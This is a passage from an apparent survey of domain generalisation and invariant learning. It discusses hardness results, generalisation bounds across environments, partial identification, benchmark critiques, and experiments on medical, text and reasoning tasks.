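The computational difficulty remains even when the data identify the right variables. Gu and colleagues prove this for problems that satisfy the identification condition of Fan and colleagues, under which no set containing a spurious variable is stable. A fast algorithm for these problems would yield fast randomised algorithms for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Finding an approximate answer is also hard if its predictions must be sufficiently close to those of an invariant set. More data would not help, because the learner is already assumed to know the exact covariances.

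The result is about the worst case, and further assumptions can make the problem easy. If the true causes are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, and the identification condition holds, the learner can regress the label on each variable separately and keep those whose coefficient does not change across environments. Gu and colleagues turn this into a penalty on each variable, proportional to how much its coefficient varies. A large enough penalty gives the causal predictor, and a smaller one gives a compromise between the causal predictor and ordinary regression. A more general version compares larger sets of variables, which takes longer but relies on weaker assumptions.

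### Hardness for typical cases

Zhou and colleagues ask whether the problem can also be hard for randomly generated data. They assume a source of examples (Z, Y) in which the label Y depends on Z only through one hidden direction v that involves few coordinates. They also assume that a polynomial number of examples is enough to determine v, but that no fast algorithm can find it.

This becomes an invariance problem when examples are drawn separately in each environment and one spurious feature, W = μₑY + noise, is added. The invariant subspace is then the direction v. An exhaustive search can find v by scoring a fine grid of directions on how well they predict the label and how little their covariance with the label changes between environments. A fast method that approximated v would contradict the assumption. Two environments are enough for this argument.

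| | Gu and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner has to find | A set of observed variables | A direction in the input |
| What the learner knows | Exact covariances | A polynomial number of examples |
| Hard cases | Specially constructed | Randomly generated |
| Assumption | P ≠ NP, or its randomised counterpart when the variables are identified | No fast algorithm finds v |

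The result of Gu and colleagues assumes that P ≠ NP, which has been neither proved nor disproved. The assumption of Zhou and colleagues is less well established. It is motivated by the planted clique problem of finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Researchers conjecture that no fast algorithm can do this when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points in the network. A proof that P ≠ NP would not settle this conjecture, because the conjecture concerns typical networks rather than the worst ones. Zhou and colleagues state that their assumption does not follow from known results about planted cliques. The assumption fails in the simplest version of their setting, where the covariance between Z and Y points along v, so simple averaging reveals v.

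The difficulty in their construction also has little to do with spurious features. The covariance between W and the label changes with the environment, so W is easy to detect and discard. The remaining task is to find v, which would be just as hard with one environment and no spurious feature.

Zhou and colleagues list several conditions under which faster methods can work. For example, the invariant subspace may involve only a few coordinates, or the correlations of spurious features may change visibly while those of invariant features stay fixed. They suggest that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly meet the second condition.

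### Environments drawn at random

Another kind of guarantee replaces causal assumptions with the assumption that environments are drawn at random from one population, much as examples are in ordinary learning theory. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) calculate how many training environments this requires. They fix an acceptable error τ, such as 30%, and assume that some classifier in the chosen class has an error of at most τ − α in every environment, where α is a small margin. Their method picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case error across the training environments.

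The answer depends on the domain shattering dimension, D. This is the size of the largest set of environments with the following property: however one divides the set into two groups, some classifier in the class has an error below τ − α throughout the first group and above τ throughout the second. If D is large, good results in some environments say little about the others. With n training environments and probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the population in which the chosen classifier's error exceeds τ is at most of order

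(D·log²n + log(1/δ)) / n

Dwork and colleagues show that no method can do much better in general. D is 1 if all the environments are similar enough, and it is at most a constant times log(1/α) times the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. Any class learnable in the ordinary sense is therefore learnable here too.

Minimising the average error would not give this guarantee. Suppose one classifier has an error of 30% in every environment, while another has no errors in half the environments and an error of 50% in the rest. The second has a lower average error, 25%, but exceeds the 30% limit in half the environments.

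The guarantee places no limit on error in the remaining share of environments. Suppose that shape agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere, while colour agrees 80% or 90% of the time in 99% of environments and only 10% of the time in the other 1%. With 50 training environments, there is a 61% chance that none has the reversed colours. A learner choosing between shape and colour would then pick colour, because colour's highest training error is 20%, compared with 25% for shape. The colour classifier's error is below 30% in 99% of environments, which satisfies the guarantee, but it is 90% in the rest. The learner would need about 300 training environments for a 95% chance of seeing a reversed one. If the population contains no reversed environments, the learner will never see one in training, and the guarantee does not cover them.

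Two papers from September 2026 bound the average error over the unseen environments without assuming random draws. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a minimum number of examples per environment, which falls as the number of environments grows, but not to zero. With the paper's illustrative constants and a target excess training error of 0.1, the minimum is about 142 examples per environment when there are ten environments, and never less than 50 however many there are.

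This formula cannot hold as generally as the paper states, because the paper allows each environment to have its own best classifier. If two environments have the same inputs but opposite labels, every classifier averages 50% error across the two, however many examples it is trained on.

*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) derives similar bounds for training with a penalty on complex predictors. However, one step of the proof understates the probability of high losses. For two environments with one example each, where each loss is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the step implies that both losses are 1 at most 2% of the time, but the true figure is 25%.

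Even if the proofs were repaired, the bounds in both papers would include a term for the distance between the training and unseen environments, which training cannot reduce. For the original Colored MNIST, this term alone adds at least 1.6 to the bound on the error rate, so the bound guarantees nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

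## Partly met assumptions and the evidence from real datasets

Real training environments often vary in fewer ways than the theorems require. The learner can then achieve only partial identification and must guard against the worst case consistent with the data. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2024), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, calculate how much protection this gives in a linear model.

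### The worst case that the data leave open

Their model has two equations:

X = A + η

Y = β*·X + ξ

The vector β* holds the causal weights of the inputs. Only the shift A changes between environments, and one training environment has no shift. A is independent of the noise terms η and ξ, but hidden common causes may make η and ξ correlated.

The training data determine β* only in the directions in which the training environments shift the inputs. In any other direction, the data cannot distinguish a causal effect from the influence of a hidden common cause.

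Suppose two inputs, X₁ and X₂, have independent noise terms with variance 1, and the training environments shift only X₁. The data then show that X₁ has a causal weight of 1 and that the rest of the label, Y − X₁, has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with X₂. This covariance could arise because X₂ causes Y with weight 0.5, or it could come entirely from a hidden common cause of X₂ and Y. Even a causal weight of −1 for X₂ would fit if the common cause were strong enough.

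Let Θ be the set of all models that fit the training distributions. The worst-case robust risk of a predictor β is its highest error over these models and over all the shifts that may occur at test time:

max over θ in Θ of ( max over allowed shifts of E[(Y − β·X)²] )

The best achievable robustness is the lowest value that any β can reach. No method can guarantee a lower error from the same data and assumptions. If all the models in Θ imply the same worst-case risk, this definition reduces to the usual one.

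The risk is finite only if something limits the causal weights, so Kostin and colleagues assume that the length of β* is at most a known number C. They prove that new directions of shift then add

γ′ · (C_ker + length of the predictor's weights in the new directions)²

to the predictor's risk. Here γ′ is the largest mean squared shift in any new direction, and C_ker is the greatest length that the undetermined part of β* could have. The formula covers the case where the true weights are as large as possible and have the opposite sign to the predictor's.

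In the example, let C = √2, so the true weight of X₂ lies between −1 and 1. A predictor with weight 1 on X₁ and weight b ≥ 0 on X₂ has a worst-case robust risk of γ′(1 + b)² + 1 − b + b².

| Mean squared shift in X₂ | Ordinary regression, b = 0.5 | X₂ ignored, b = 0 | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75, with b = 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.13, with b = 0.25 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00, with b = 0 |
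| 10 | 23.25 | 11.00 | 11.00, with b = 0 |

As larger shifts become possible, the best predictor relies less on X₂, and from 0.5 onwards it doesn't use X₂ at all. Its risk continues to rise because X₂ may be a cause of the label.

Anchor regression, an earlier method, protects against stronger shifts in the directions already seen in training, and is optimal if no new directions occur. In the example, it gives X₂ a weight of 0.5, as ordinary regression does, so it is no safer when X₂ shifts. Kostin and colleagues show that, for large shifts in new directions, the worst-case risk of both methods generally rises faster than the lowest achievable worst-case risk.

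The test used measurements of gene activity in single cells, some of which had one gene switched off. The task was to predict the activity of one gene from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each method was trained on unaltered cells and on cells with one of the three predictor genes switched off. The share of test cells with a different predictor gene switched off ranged from 0% to 100%. The results cover 28 target genes, with three training sets for each.

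With no new interventions, anchor regression and a related method, DRIG, had the lowest errors. Once a third of the test cells came from new interventions, both did worse than ordinary regression. The predictor that minimises the worst-case robust risk did better than all three, and its advantage grew with the share of test cells from new interventions. This result is encouraging because real gene activity may not follow the linear model.

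The method needs limits on the causal weights and on the size of new shifts, but the training data don't provide either. It also assumes that the equation generating the label is the same in every environment.

### When the label's own mechanism changes

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, allow the label's response to its causes to change in any way. They require instead that some effects of the label arise in the same way everywhere. Their central condition, environment-label separation, is that the probability of each label y in environment e can be written as

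P(Yᵉ = y | X_Sᵉ = x) = ρ_y(x, ψᵉ(x))

X_S is a chosen subset of the observed inputs. The function ρ_y is the same in every environment, so a learner can estimate it from labelled training data. The function ψᵉ may change, but it does not depend on the label, so the learner can estimate it from unlabelled inputs in the new environment.

A medical example shows how this works with two classes. Suppose age influences whether patients are ill, and illness raises the level of a blood marker. Among 60-year-olds, the marker averages 8 in ill patients and 2 in healthy ones at every hospital, but the share of 60-year-olds who are ill varies. Let p be this share at a new hospital and m the average marker among all its 60-year-olds. Two equations then hold:

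m = 8p + 2(1 − p)

1 = p + (1 − p)

In matrix form, the vector (m, 1) equals V times the vector (p, 1 − p), where V has the rows (8, 2) and (1, 1). Multiplying by the inverse of V gives p = m/6 − 1/3. If the marker averages 6.5 at the new hospital, 75% of its 60-year-olds are ill, so the classifier labels patients of this age as ill. Here, ψᵉ is the vector (m, 1), and ρ is multiplication by the inverse of V.

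The classifier uses the marker only through its average at each age. It ignores the patient's own marker level, although that would help to tell ill patients from healthy ones.

Goddard and Xiang prove that environment-label separation holds under these conditions:

- The chosen effects of the label have the same equations and the same noise in every environment.
- X_S contains all the other direct causes of those effects, and nothing that the label influences.
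- The matrix V is invertible for every value of X_S. With L classes, this takes L − 1 such effects.

A hidden common cause of the label and its causes does no harm unless it also directly influences the chosen effects. If there are too few suitable effects, the method can be used with an assumed formula for the label's probabilities, but the theorem does not cover this.

Inverting the matrix can magnify errors. In the example, an error of 0.3 in the average marker changes p by 0.05. If the averages for ill and healthy patients were 5.5 and 4.5, the same error would change p by 0.3.

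The main drawback is that the method needs unlabelled inputs from the test environment. It therefore adapts to an environment it can already observe, whereas the earlier guarantees cover environments about which the learner has no data. The method also assumes that the marker responds to illness in the new hospital as it did in training, which the learner can check only where it has labels.

In simulations with two classes and a changed label mechanism, the method was correct about 95% of the time, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network and about 50% for stabilised regression, an invariance-based method.

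Goddard and Xiang also used a light tunnel, a tabletop apparatus in which a coloured lamp shines through two polarising filters onto sensors. The label was the brightness of the lamp's green component, divided into three levels. This brightness came from a low, medium or high range, depending on the environment, while the sensors worked the same way in all three. Each environment served once as the test environment, with 1,000 repetitions on random samples of 750 observations per environment.

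The neural-network version of the method had the highest accuracy in all three cases. An ordinary neural network and logistic regression averaged at most about 50% when the low or high range was held out, and 25% for the medium range. However, the experiment changed only how often each brightness occurred, not how the label responds to its causes, which is the harder case that the theory allows. The rival methods also did not use the unlabelled test data, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from those data.

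### Ordinary training on image benchmarks

For image classifiers, most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that hold out one environment for testing. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven datasets and found that carefully tuned ERM matched the best results on all of them. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the comparison showed that most of the gains reported earlier had come from inconsistent testing.

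More recent methods have a small lead. PACS is a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and each method trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists these accuracies:

| Method | Average over the four styles | Tested on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.8% | 77.1% |
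| IRM | 81.1% | 71.1% |
| CORAL | 83.5% | 77.1% |
| Fishr | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| SAGM | 86.4% | 81.0% |

IRM does worse than ERM in both columns, and the best method beats ERM by 2.6 points on average. The sketch results for SAGM varied by about three points between runs.

These small differences have several possible explanations. Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, attribute them to the small number of training environments and prove a lower bound on how many a learner needs. PACS provides three, which in the linear Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues is enough for at most two spurious dimensions, and photographs and sketches surely differ in more than two. Wang and Veitch's explanation, that many methods enforce the wrong condition for the causal graph, could also apply. The benchmarks also may not penalise reliance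 on spurious features.

### Can the benchmarks reveal spurious features?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for this last possibility in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* Models with higher accuracy on data like the training data usually also have higher accuracy in the test environment, a pattern called accuracy on the line. This pattern should not appear if the models get some of their accuracy from spurious features that are misleading in the test environment.

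The coloured digits show why a shift can fail to reveal a spurious feature. In the usual test environment, colour's relation to the label reverses, so the colour classifier does worse than the shape classifier despite its higher training accuracy. If colour matched the label 80% of the time at test, the colour classifier would still be ahead, by 80% to 75%. ERM would score well on such a benchmark because using colour would improve accuracy there. Redrawing all the digits in a different style would make the shift look larger, but colour would still be the better predictor.

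Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that a strong positive relation between the two accuracies is incompatible with these conditions. Most of the widely used benchmarks they examined show that relation, so they conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for judging whether removing spurious features helps. ERM's good results on these datasets are therefore weak evidence against invariant methods. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends building future benchmarks with data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can break an existing correlation.

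Some existing datasets may still contain the right kind of shift in part of their test data. Suppose a new model is more accurate than an old one on the training environments. The old model is 70% accurate on both halves of the test images, while the new one is 95% accurate on one half and 60% on the other. The new model's overall accuracy is higher, at 77.5%, but this average hides the half on which it does worse.

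Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such subsets with a method called OODSelect. According to MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for test examples that the models most accurate in the training environment tended to get wrong. They set aside examples that were simply hard to classify. In widely used benchmarks, they found subsets where models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on the new data. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test set.

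This kind of search is designed to find failures, so finding some does not prove that a spurious feature caused them. However, the examples within a subset share recognisable content, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Invariant methods could now be compared on these subsets, where relying on the wrong feature leads to errors.

### Testing the conditions on medical data

Benchmark scores do not show which assumption failed. *DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests the conditions of its theorem more directly. It considers medical studies that enrol different groups of people. If one study enrols older patients with Alzheimer's disease and younger healthy people, both brain scans and memory tests may lead a model to use age as a sign of disease.

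The method estimates how enrolment changes the distribution of the latent features within each disease state, then removes that part of the evidence. The learner has no access to the true disease state. The theorem requires latent features that are Gaussian within each state, with covariances that are the same in every study. It also requires at least three studies that differ in enrolment but measure patients in the same way.

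The simulation reversed the enrolment pattern at test time. The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. In one column, the simulated disease only shifts the features, and in the other it also changes how they interact.

| AUROC for the disease state | Shifts only | Interactions too |
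|---|---|---|
| True latent features, no correction | 0.043 | 0.265 |
| True latent features, with correction | 0.883 | 0.825 |
| Learned latent features, with correction | 0.118 | 0.306 |

The correction works when the learner receives the true latent features, but does worse than guessing when the learner has to learn them from the simulated measurements. Transforming the learned features brings them closer to the assumed distribution but hardly changes the AUROC. In this case, the unmet condition is the recovery of suitable latent features, which is also the hardest step to guarantee in the nonlinear theorems.

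On intensive care records, the full method predicted hospital deaths slightly better than ERM. Its AUROC was 0.036 higher than ERM's when the models were trained on one database and tested on the other, and 0.035 higher in the opposite direction. The two databases differ in how hospitals record and measure patients, which violates one of the theorem's conditions. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues call these results exploratory because they had looked at some of the test data in earlier rounds of development.

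### Text classifiers with constructed environments

In earlier experiments on whether one sentence follows from another, IRM helped little when the environments were genres, which, like text sources, are an obvious choice for language data. IRM did better when the researchers built environments that differed in a known bias. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) take this second approach in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, varying why the spurious feature is related to the label.

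They froze DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, and trained only a linear classifier on its output. Each dataset had two training environments in which a shortcut usually pointed to the right label, but more reliably in one than in the other. For example, inserted words matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment, the shortcut was reversed.

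| Test accuracy, ERM → IRM | Book reviews | News articles | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label generates the shortcut | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| A hidden common cause links them | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection of examples links them | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases, but it scored 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training data. Even a small difference in the shortcut's reliability was often enough, though larger differences tended to help more.

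Grunenwald and colleagues state IRM's usual conditions, that the shortcut varies and that the relation between the rest of the text and the label is stable, and they built their data to satisfy both. This design probably also explains why two environments were enough, even though DistilBERT represents each text with 768 numbers. Only one shortcut varied, and the Gaussian model's threshold for one spurious dimension is two environments.

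A second experiment used an existing association between gender and profession in short biographies. The two training environments still came from resampling, with the person's gender typical of the profession in 99% of biographies in one and 80% in the other. The test data reversed the association. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, it rose from 8% to 47%, still below chance.

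A third experiment inserted actors' names into film reviews, Morgan Freeman mostly into positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. These names may already have had positive or negative associations for the language model.

| Accuracy | ERM | IRM, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The name agrees with the review | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| No name inserted | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| The name contradicts the review | 57.4% | 67.1% |

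IRM made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but also less accurate on unaltered reviews. A penalty one tenth as strong gave slightly higher overall test accuracy than ERM (74.5% against 73.9%), but most of the sensitivity remained. Someone choosing the penalty by overall accuracy would therefore keep a classifier that still relies on the names.

Shortcuts also affect reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training and can learn to favour long answers or a certain style. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a method for reducing reliance on shortcuts, but states that results in deployed systems will depend on how representative the human preference data are.

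### Reasoning problems in four domains

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) treats mathematics, medicine, law and science as environments when training a small language model on the written reasoning of a larger one. The larger model, GPT-4.5, reduces a problem to its logical structure and writes a version for each domain. The smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, is meant to learn the logic the four versions share rather than the vocabulary of one domain.

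For each group of four versions, the method computes the gradient of the loss on each version. It then multiplies the average gradient for each weight by exp(−τV), where V is the variance of that weight's gradient across the domains and τ sets how strongly this variance shrinks the gradient. Weights whose gradients vary more across domains therefore change more slowly.

On a test of advanced reasoning that included fields left out of training, the accuracies were:

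| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 65.1% |
| IRM | 69.1% |
| Best earlier method tested | 73.2% |
| New method, trained on a single domain | 65.8% |
| Four domains, ordinary average gradient | 75.1% |
| Four domains, full method | 79.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the rewritten problems, which raise accuracy by 9.3 points over the single-domain version even with the ordinary average gradient. Reducing the disputed changes adds another 4.3 points. The test also depends on keeping all versions of an original problem together in either the training or the test data. When versions appeared in both, accuracy rose by about ten points because the model recognised the structure of the test problems.

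Cheng and colleagues state two identifying assumptions. The first is that the model's weights divide into an invariant part and a spurious part, and that the loss is the sum of one term for each part. They concede that this is unlikely to hold strictly in a large language model, where features are entangled, but argue that the method would still work approximately. The second is that, at the ERM solution, the gradients for every spurious weight have opposite signs in at least two domains. They consider this guaranteed if the domains are distinct enough, but do not report measuring it.

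Even if both assumptions held, the update rule would not rule out ERM's solution. The factor exp(−τV) is always positive, so the adjusted gradient is zero exactly where the ordinary average gradient is zero. A linear classifier trained with this rule on the coloured digits for long enough would reach the same colour-based solution as ERM. In a large network with many solutions, the rule can change which one training reaches. The higher accuracy suggests that the rule helped here, but the theory does not show that the solution depends on the logic alone.
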